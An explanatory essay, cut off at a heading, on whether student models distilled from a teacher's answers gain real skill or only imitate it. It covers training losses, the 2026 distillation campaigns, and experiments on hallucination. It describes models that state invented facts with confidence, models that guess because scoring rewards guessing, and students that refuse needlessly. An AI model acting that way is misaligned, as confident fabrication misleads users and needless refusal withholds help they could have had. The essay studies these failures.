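# Learning from a Teacher Model's Outputs Without Its Reasoning: Capability or Imitation?

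## What the student sees, and what would count as capability

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, describes it as prompting a model to generate text, then using that text as training data for a different model. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and the aim is a student that does much of what the teacher does at a lower cost. AI companies routinely do this with their own models.

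Many of the strongest language models are now reasoning models, which write a long step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The companies that sell access to these models mostly hide the traces from users, so a person who collects a teacher's outputs gets the answers, perhaps with explanations, but not the working that came before them. People disagree about what a student model can learn from these outputs. Some think it learns to sound like the teacher and to make things up where it lacks the teacher's knowledge. Others think it acquires real skills, much as a person can learn mathematics from worked solutions without watching anyone do it.

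### Training on a teacher's text

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a student that has already learned from a great deal of text, gives it a prompt x together with the teacher's response y, and adjusts the student so that y becomes more probable. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the student assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With p for the student's probabilities, the quantity that training pushes down (the loss) is

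L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the target text. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds about 1.39 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds about 0.11. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's confident mistakes just as it does the correct lines.

The developer also decides which tokens enter the sum. *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of shortened reasoning traces, counts only the tokens of the response and leaves the question out, which is common practice. An experiment on legal summaries, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), narrows the sum further. In one of its settings the student gets the ordinary request for a summary, but the loss covers only the teacher's reasoning and the student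 never sees the finished summary. (A more naive version of that setting produced students that often went on reasoning when someone asked them to summarise.)

Distillation in its older, technical sense could give the student more than text. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) traces the idea to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015 on moving capabilities from a large model to a small one, and the practice of training on whole teacher-written outputs to Kim and Rush in 2016. In the classic set-up the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Writing q for those, the loss becomes

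L = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher, about to state a total, gives 90% to "42" and 8% to "46". A student that learns from sampled text will usually just see "42". One that learns from the full probabilities also sees that 46 was the near miss, and how near.

Averaged over many samples of the teacher's text, the loss on sampled tokens equals the loss on the teacher's full probabilities, so both train the student towards the same behaviour. Sampled text carries less information per example, but a developer who can only buy text can make up some of the difference by asking the same question many times. Some methods need the probabilities themselves. *TraceForge* (2026) mentions one, MiniLLM, which reverses the comparison and penalises the student for writing text that has a low probability under the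 teacher.

A developer's access to a teacher model depends largely on whether it owns the model. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a company distilling its own model can use the teacher's probabilities or even its internal activations. Outsiders typically have only the outputs. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that people now say "distillation" for any use of a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller one, which outsiders can also do.

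A hidden trace takes away something that repeated sampling does not restore. If r stands for the trace and a for the visible answer, the teacher's probability of giving that answer is

q(a | x) = Σᵣ q(r | x) q(a | x, r)

The teacher first writes a reasoning trace r, then an answer a that depends on r. Outsiders can sample a as often as they like and learn its distribution very well, but they don't see r. A student that learns from a alone has to get from question to answer using only the steps in a, and the number of steps depends on the form of the answer.

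### One problem, four training targets

One small counting problem is to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 98 are divisible by 3 or by 7. The answer is 42. A developer could train a student on any of these texts.

| Target | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 42 |
| Worked answer | Up to 98 there are 32 multiples of 3 and 14 multiples of 7. The 4 multiples of 21 are on both lists, so the total is 32 + 14 − 4 = 42. |
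| Answer with reasoning summary | Counted the multiples of each number, then corrected for double counting. Answer: 42 |
| Full reasoning trace, then the answer | Multiples of 3: 98 ÷ 3 is 32.67, so 32. Multiples of 7: 98 ÷ 7 is exactly 14. 32 + 14 = 46. Wait, 21 is on both lists, and so is 42, so some numbers are in there twice. Multiples of 21: 21, 42, 63, 84. Next is 105, too big, so 4. 46 − 4 = 42. Check the method up to 21: 7 + 3 − 1 = 9. Listing them: 3, 6, 7, 9, 12, 14, 15, 18, 21. Also 9. Answer: 42 |

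With the bare answer, the loss has one or two terms, and the student can reduce them by memorising that the answer to this question is 42. With the trace, the loss has well over a hundred terms, which cover steps such as a wrong total, the discovery of the error and a check on a smaller case. The summary includes the idea but not the numbers.

The phrase "without the reasoning" doesn't quite describe learning from the worked answer, which contains the entire method. The student misses only the false start and the check, a small loss for a problem this easy. The loss could be large for a hard problem, because a finished proof or program often gives no hint of how its author found it or which approaches failed.

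Published experiments use the phrase "answer-only" for several of these arrangements. *Compress-Distill* makes its answer-only version by deleting the teacher's thinking and keeping whatever follows, so the student learns from worked answers if that is a written solution and from bare answers if it is just a number. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, starts from problems that already have reference answers and uses a teacher only to write reasoning for the students that get it. The answer-only student in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also learns from the dataset's correct answers. Students like these have no teacher, so their results are evidence about bare answers as training data but provide little evidence about what passes from one model to another.

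In other experiments the student sees reasoning, but not the teacher's own. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* describes Trace Inversion, a method in which a separate model reconstructs reasoning by writing a trace that fits the teacher's questions, final answers and, where available, summaries. *TraceForge* keeps the answers of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, fixed and varies only the source of the trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) compares students trained on original traces with students trained on rewritten ones.

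The word "summary" can also mislead. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, each question with its correct answer and asked for "a concise summary of the reasoning steps". They got usable text for 2,408 of 2,674 examples. GPT-5-mini had no earlier trace to summarise, so it composed reasoning to fit an answer it already had. This is also reconstructed reasoning, and it is different from the summary a provider shows in place of a real trace.

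### Facts, skill and style

"Capability" needs similar care, because a teacher's response mixes at least three things that a student might pick up.

One thing a student can learn from a teacher's outputs is facts, such as the year of a treaty or the name of a function in a software library. If a model has not stored such a fact, thinking for longer will rarely produce it. Another is skill at deriving answers. A student that has learned to solve the counting problem can also solve it with 200 in place of 98, even though no one has told it that the answer is then 85. The third is style, which includes tone, length, layout, a confident manner, and the habit of restating the question at the start.

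Imitating a teacher's style and gaining its skill are separate outcomes. A student might learn to write "Wait, some numbers are in there twice" and then subtract the wrong number, or it might get better at arithmetic and still sound nothing like its teacher. The worry about invented answers mostly concerns facts, because the student has no way to work out what the teacher knew. Evidence that students invent facts does not by itself show that skills fail to transfer, and a student's success at mathematics is little evidence that it will answer questions about case law accurately. Many real tasks require both facts and skills. For example, answering a medical question may require knowing a dosage and doing a calculation.

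### Checks that separate skill from style

Style is the easiest of these to notice and to mistake for the others. Five checks help tell them apart, and few experiments pass all five.

The most basic check is to test the student model before it has seen any of the teacher's outputs. *Beyond the Answer* includes this baseline as the "Raw Model". Without it, a score of 60% after training could be a large gain or a slight loss. Even a clear gain doesn't show that the student learned the skill from the teacher, because it may already have had the skill and needed only practice with the test's format. Comparing training runs that differ only in the target text partly addresses this problem. If two kinds of target text produce the same gain, the difference between them probably didn't cause it.

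Scoring should not depend on how an answer sounds, but human or model raters may give credit for fluency. Comparing a number with a reference number, or running a program on test cases, avoids this problem. Even then, a student can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning or luck. For example, blind guessing scores about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each that appears in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*.

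Some of the questions should also be out-of-domain, meaning from a different source than the training data. A student that has practised on ten thousand counting problems may do well on the next hundred because it has learned the template. Where a domain ends is a judgement call. Replacing 98 with 200 hardly counts as leaving it, and switching to a geometry problem surely does, but translating the same counting problem into another language is a less obvious case.

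Results also depend on how much a student can reason at test time. A model that writes out its steps can solve problems that it cannot solve when it has to answer at once, so a student that learned to reply "42" is at a disadvantage that may have little to do with what it knows. *MathShikkha* uses the same data split, decoding settings and rules for reading answers for its two groups of students, but the groups differ in their target text and in how much they may write. The students with reasoning produced 15 to 52 times as many tokens. This is a fair test of whether the longer answers are worth the extra tokens, but a less clear test of underlying skill. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* describes a related problem, in which fine-tuning makes a reasoning model stop writing out its reasoning. Such a student may have lost a skill or only stopped using it. A tester can tell which by asking every model,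 including the student before fine-tuning, for its steps under the same token limit.

The last check is whether the student declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which ordinary scoring tends to hide. *Beyond the Answer* lets its Qwen models reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the evidence is insufficient, but scores that reply as wrong. This is reasonable in its setting, where every question comes with all the supporting paragraphs, but even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then scores better on average than declining. Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −c. A student whose chance of being right is P then averages P − c(1 − P) points by answering, so it should answer only if P is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. A student that has copied its teacher's confidence without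 its teacher's knowledge would answer too often and lose points, even if its plain accuracy looked respectable. Testing it on questions with no correct answer would expose the same fault.

### The campaigns of 2026

This matters in practice because developers mostly hide their teacher models' reasoning, partly to keep others from training on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting exact reasoning traces. It cited an experiment in which students given the traces outperformed students given summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

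By then there had been most of a year of public accusations. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven China-based labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named six companies in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described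 activity going back to early July.

China's commerce ministry rejected the US accusations as groundless. It said distillation is common practice and that American firms distil Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Lambert agrees that American firms do this, and describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. He also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" in court when a lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

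*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues roughly that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much on something that brought no return. The argument has some force, but it shows at most that the firms expect a benefit, which need not come from training on a stronger model's answers alone. CNAS lists uses of a stronger model that involve no imitation of its answers, such as cleaning data or grading another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The Alibaba campaign, by Anthropic's account, sought the reasoning itself, so if Alibaba's Qwen models improved as a result, that would not be evidence about students who see only the answers.

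CNAS also says that a proper measurement would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the teacher's data and once without. Outsiders lack the starting model, the collected outputs and the rest of the training data, and a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Examining the finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, but that pattern would be equally expected whether they had distilled those skills or their developers had concentrated on them. Lambert adds that a teacher's outputs often pass through several stages. For instance, they may be used to train a small model that converts documents to text, which then produces the data for another model. It is unclear whether that final model counts as distilled from the original teacher.

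The accusers also have interests. Anthropic sells the models in question, and in its February report it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. It is well placed to count accounts and exchanges on its own service, but much less able to judge how those exchanges affected someone else's model. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That is closer to the evidence needed, but interpreting it would require knowing which student Anthropic trained, what it scored beforehand, and whether the data included reasoning.

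Official statements conflict. A White House memo from April, as quoted by Defense One (2026), says that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable "on select benchmarks". Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who sent it, wrote that the makers of these models should have little confidence in the models' reliability, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This view is close to the claim that students learn to look good on tests, but agencies of the same government later called distillation the core of a successful rival's strategy.

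A crude natural experiment may be under way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that harvested data has fallen by around 90 to 99%. If the accused labs depended on that data, their progress might slow, though they could also turn to other teacher models or to data they had already stored. CNAS instead recommends controlled experiments on models small enough to train twice, and accepts that the results may not carry over perfectly to the largest models.

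## The argument that imitation teaches a model to make things up

Doubts about the reliability of distilled models predate the campaigns of 2026. By 2023, some prominent researchers were arguing that training a model on someone else's answers encourages it to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. They were writing about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce a demonstrator's words or actions. At first the demonstrator was usually a person who wrote good answers, but in distillation it is the teacher model.

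The argument runs as follows.

1. The demonstrator answers from information that the student lacks.
2. The student's loss falls when it gives the demonstrator's answer, whether or not it has that information.
3. The student therefore learns to assert an answer whether or not it knows one.

"Know" is shorthand here. A model knows an answer if it reliably gives that answer when someone asks.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its original training text, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to turn that graph into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to state facts it has.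 Suppose the data also include a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, "Solo", was not in the original training text. The answer is correct, but the model learns from it to produce a film title without any basis for one.

Schulman extended the point from human writers to teacher models. His example was the recipe behind Alpaca, an early student model. He predicted that a smaller network with a smaller knowledge graph, trained on ChatGPT's output, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. He made this prediction before there was much evidence either way.

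Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gave a more detailed version of the argument and separated two things that can happen in the Han Solo case. The model may memorise that one question and its answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, and learn to make up a plausible title. So the third step follows from the first two premises only if the student also learns something general from examples it can't account for.

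Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a document in the prompt, because the document contains everything the summary needs, or to writing a story, because a story is meant to be invented. He expected training on GPT outputs to work well for teaching a model to follow instructions and badly for teaching it to answer factual questions.

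Readers raised two objections in the comments on Goldberg's note. The first was that Schulman's picture seems to leave the knowledge graph fixed. Fine-tuning that changes all of the model's weights might add "Solo" to the graph, just as the original training added everything else. The second was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, had reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The objections don't refute the argument, but they show that its conclusion needs to be tested by experiment. Researchers have since done this by fine-tuning models on facts the models had not already learned.

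### A hundred questions

Suppose a teacher answers 100 factual questions correctly, and the student knows the answers to 60 of them. The student's training data contain only confident answers, so it answers all 100 questions, getting 60 right and making up the other 40 answers. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, it scores 60 − 40 = 20. If it had declined to answer the 40 it didn't know, it would have scored 60.

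Ordinary accuracy is 60% for both students, so it doesn't distinguish them. It can even put them in the wrong order, because the guessing student reaches 64% if a tenth of its invented answers happen to be right.

Using a teacher that sometimes responds "I don't know" may not solve the problem. For example, a second teacher can answer 80 of the 100 questions correctly and declines the other 20. The student can still answer 60 correctly, 50 of them among the teacher's 80 and 10 among the 20 the teacher declines. If the student copies the teacher's behaviour perfectly, it answers 80 questions, gets 50 right and makes up answers to 30, for a net score of 20 again. It also declines 10 questions that it could have answered correctly.

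| What the student does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Always answers, and a tenth of its guesses are right | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 |
| Declines when the second teacher would | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Declines when it does not know | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

The teacher's refusals reflect gaps in its own knowledge, and the student has different gaps. Schulman made the same point about human demonstrators. Cloning can teach a model to express uncertainty, but not when to do so. A developer who doesn't know which facts the student has learned can only use crude rules. Goldberg gives the example of never answering questions about people, which he calls a very weak proxy for declining when the answer is unknown.

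The 10 needless refusals are the opposite error, which appears wherever the student knows more than its teacher. For example, a new student may have read about events that happened after the teacher's training ended. Habits other than refusing are affected too. A student that copied how often its teacher used a calculator would use one too often if it were better than the teacher at mental arithmetic, and too rarely if it were worse. Needless refusals make a student look less capable than it is, but they usually do less harm than invented answers, because the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

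### Guesses that turn into evidence

The argument so far covers a single invented answer. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) had already worked out what happens when an imitating model continues after its guess. Their simplest example is a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

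Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the box that someone opens. In the records every opened box contains the prize, so the model learns that P(prize | a) = 1. As a prediction about the expert, this is correct. Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time, and whichever box it picks, it then predicts a prize with certainty. The right probability is

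P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

where do(a) stands for an action that the model itself chose without knowing θ. The expert's choice was evidence about θ, but the model's own choice isn't. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting mistake a delusion.

They also note that sampling an action from the learned probabilities is equivalent to drawing a value of θ at random and then acting as the expert would if that value were true. This explains how a student can be uncertain and still sound sure. Its probabilities for the year of a treaty might reasonably be spread over 1848, 1849 and 1850, but its reply will name one of those years in the same flat tone that the teacher used when it had the correct date.

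Whatever the student writes next builds on that year. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text the model is continuing. In its training data, people who named an author generally knew who the author was, so the model continues as if it were certain that Maxwell wrote the paper.

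A second game, in which a player chooses among five slot-machine arms, shows how strong the effect can be. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third. Together, the two changes double the odds, so the model grows more confident in an arm after losing on it. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for such a model, and in two of them it settles on a wrong arm. In the three runs where the model doesn't count its own pulls as evidence, it ends up mostly on the best one. The doubling follows from the probabilities, and the runs only illustrate its effect.

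More data and bigger models do not remove this bias, because it comes from what the records leave out. It shrinks when the hidden variable can be inferred from the model's input, so Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains.

The length of the target text should therefore matter, because a student that writes two pages has far more room to build on a bad guess than one that replies only "42".

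### From missing facts to missing derivations

Replacing θ with the reasoning trace applies the argument to hidden reasoning. The student never sees the trace, so the first premise seems to hold for mathematics as it does for film titles.

This step is only partly sound. In the box game, nothing the model can see reveals where the prize is, but the teacher worked out its trace from the question and what it already knew. If the trace contains only arithmetic and logic, the question alone determines the answer. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 7, for instance, there is no hidden variable for a student that can count multiples, because it doesn't need to see how the teacher did it.

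Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give one example of an error that reasoning can fix and one that it can't. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts letters by spelling the word out one letter at a time, but this method would not have helped with the birthday.

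Even when the question determines the answer, the student must be able to derive that answer in the space its training allows. An encrypted message can determine its own decryption although no feasible computation will find it, which is why Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid reply to a request to decrypt one. A student that has learned to reply with a bare answer must do all the work before it writes the first token. On problems where it can't, it is in the same position as with the birthday, and its loss still falls when it gives a plausible number.

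With a worked answer, the student may be able to derive each step from the line before, and the first premise is false for those steps. It is true wherever the teacher did work that the answer doesn't show. For example, a teacher might try six other numbers in its hidden trace before writing a proof that begins "Consider the remainder after division by 13". The student sees only the number that worked. On a new problem, it may write a similar sentence with an unsuitable number and continue as though the choice were good, as the model in the earlier example did with Maxwell. Reports of checking carry the same risk. When a teacher writes that it has confirmed a result on a smaller case, it may have done so, but a student can learn to write the sentence without doing the check.

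Some traces also include outside facts, such as an obscure theorem the teacher recalls or a dosage it looks up. The original argument applies unchanged to those parts of the traces.

The argument is therefore weaker for skills than for facts. It applies when the student can't supply the missing steps, and how often that happens depends on the student, the problem and how much working the answer shows. One of Goldberg's readers noticed this difficulty in 2023, citing a report that fine-tuning had improved a model's arithmetic and suggesting that algorithmic tasks might need their own category. Learning theory covers in more detail which derivations a student can learn from answers alone.

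### Proposed remedies

Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning, in which the student would lose points for an invented film title and gain them for a correct one. With this method, the developer doesn't need to know in advance which facts the student has. Schulman wanted to combine it with behaviour cloning, which would teach a model how to express doubt or admit an error, while reinforcement learning would teach it when to do so.

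Goldberg also suggested a way to do this without human graders: a second model judges whether the student's answer means the same as a reference answer. In distillation, the teacher's output could serve as the reference. The student would then be graded against that output instead of trained to copy it, which wouldn't require the teacher's reasoning.

Both men acknowledged difficulties. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce "I don't know" if the student never says it, so Goldberg would first teach the phrase with supervised examples, though the student might then say it too often. The scores also have to be right. If a wrong answer in the hundred-question example carried no penalty, reinforcement learning would produce a student that always guesses. Schulman added that the reward models OpenAI was using in 2023 predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not by how much, and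 that people tend to approve of what sounds convincing. Long answers are even harder to score, because a single error may be hidden in 100 lines of code.

Another approach is to fit the training targets to the student's own knowledge. Schulman regarded this as the ideal for behaviour cloning, and noted that models seem able to judge whether they know the answer to a simple question. A developer could ask the student each question several times before training, keep the teacher's answer where the student is usually right, and write "I don't know" everywhere else. This would probably reduce invention, but the student would learn none of the facts that only the teacher had. The filter makes sense for facts such as birthdays, but it would defeat the purpose of training on skills such as mathematics, because the problems a student can't yet solve are the ones it most needs to practise.

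Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy specifically for delusions. The student acts first, the expert then shows what it would have done at that point, and the student trains on the expert's choice. This teaches the student not to treat its own earlier guesses as evidence, although its first guess is still a guess. The method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the student does. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, such as a stored collection of a teacher's outputs. Douglas and colleagues later proved that a model can do without the expert if it trains repeatedly on its own actions, with feedback from the environment about which ones succeeded. They demonstrated this in simple games rather than in language.

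### Hallucination without imitation of a teacher

A student may also hallucinate for reasons that have little to do with its teacher. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining, when a model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, and to the way developers score models afterwards.

The pretraining argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Build a classifier from the model that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. If the classifier is wrong at a rate err_c, the model's own rate of producing errors satisfies

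err ≥ 2 err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with those statements' share of real text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, put the result more simply in a talk (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*): "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". A model can avoid hallucinating by always answering "I don't know", but then δ is large and the model fits its training text poorly.

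The result gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A pretrained model's error rate on them should be at least about the share of such facts in its training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training data is true and some are admissions of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for questions and answers, and compare its training examples to those used in distillation. It is tempting to apply the theorem directly to students, but the numbers don't allow it. With N training examples and a share s of one-off facts, the full bound is

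err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so with s = 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, leaving 18% before δ is subtracted. With 10,000 examples, a plausible size for a fine-tuning set, the third term alone is 0.90, and the bound falls below zero. The theorem is more useful for explaining why a student already makes things up before distillation than for predicting what distillation adds.

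A simpler argument is that common scoring methods reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select models by their accuracy on such tests end up selecting models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

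*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested four leading reasoning models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and told them how they would be scored. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Having the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed reduced the number of errors. This safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the ordinary test from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but it raised the model's net score with a 1-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52 per question.

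These results show that teachers sometimes guess too, rather than answering from knowledge. A student that copies a wrong guess learns a false statement as well as the habit of guessing. On the other hand, a small student needn't be worse than a large one at recognising its limits. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can respond to a question in Māori by saying it doesn't know, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

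They also mean that a test of Schulman's prediction needs the student model before distillation as a baseline. If a distilled student invents answers to 40 questions out of 100, training on the teacher's outputs explains only the increase over the number the student invented before.

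## Experiments that fine-tune models on facts they do not know

Researchers can test Schulman's prediction without a teacher model by finding questions that a model can't answer, fine-tuning it on the correct answers, and comparing it with a copy trained only on questions it could already answer. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024).

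### Known and unknown questions

They used PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023, and EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions built from database facts, such as "What is the capital of France?". Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as highly known if the model's top answer was right under every prompt, and as maybe known if it was right under only some. A fact was weakly known if the top answer was always wrong but random samples sometimes included the right one, and unknown if the right answer never appeared.

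They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ran from none to all. The model learned the known examples much faster. When its accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it nearly all the rest, and its accuracy on test questions then fell. The fall was roughly linear. If k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set, then

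accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

so learning an unknown fact cost about as much as learning a known one gained.

A model trained only on unknown facts got 37.5% of the test questions right if training stopped early, and 25.8% if it ran to the end. Its accuracy fell even on highly known test questions, from about 96% to about 56%. A model trained only on maybe-known facts scored 43.6% with early stopping and 43.2% with full training, so long training did little harm by itself.

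Early stopping therefore avoids most of the damage by leaving most of the new facts unlearned. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered about 59% of the test questions and got about 62% of those right, compared with answering every question and getting 43% right before the change. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the score per 100 questions rises from −14 to about +14.

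The main result, the fall from 96% to 56%, concerns questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so it shows that fine-tuning damaged existing knowledge or access to it. It doesn't quite test Schulman's prediction, which was about questions that a model can't answer.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at questions outside a model's knowledge. They reasoned that a model can't easily connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, but can still lower its loss with a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that it uses for all such questions:

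P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

Here i indexes the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for example i, and L is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C, while the familiar questions kept an even spread. A model that can't answer the unfamiliar questions in the second set can still cut its average loss on them from log 4 ≈ 1.39 to log 2 ≈ 0.69 by splitting its probability between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and those of the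 model trained on the second set drifted towards half B and half C.

Another experiment, on trivia questions, more directly addresses the worry about invented answers. One model was trained on the correct answer to every question. A second was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones. A control model was trained to give that response equally often, but to questions picked at random. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model gave more and more wrong answers, while the second increasingly declined to answer. The control declined about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. As Schulman had argued, refusals have to match what the student does and doesn't know.

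The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. When a right answer earned 2 points and both a wrong answer and a refusal lost 3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It refused to answer them when a refusal scored 0 instead. With that change, answering has a better expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%, and a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance. Schulman's preferred remedy therefore depends on how wrong answers and refusals are scored.

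Kang and colleagues extended the work to long answers by fine-tuning models to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots. The model trained by imitation stated more false facts as the subjects became more obscure. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, it described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. A model trained further with reinforcement learning described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

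That further training depended on a reward model, which also guessed when it scored claims about facts it had not learned. When the researchers trained it on labelled answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, it scored unfamiliar claims far too high. Training it on answers from the same base model, which tended to be wrong about facts the reward model also lacked, worked better. The reward model then learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores, and the writing model produced fewer false facts and at least as many true ones.

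### Why old knowledge suffers

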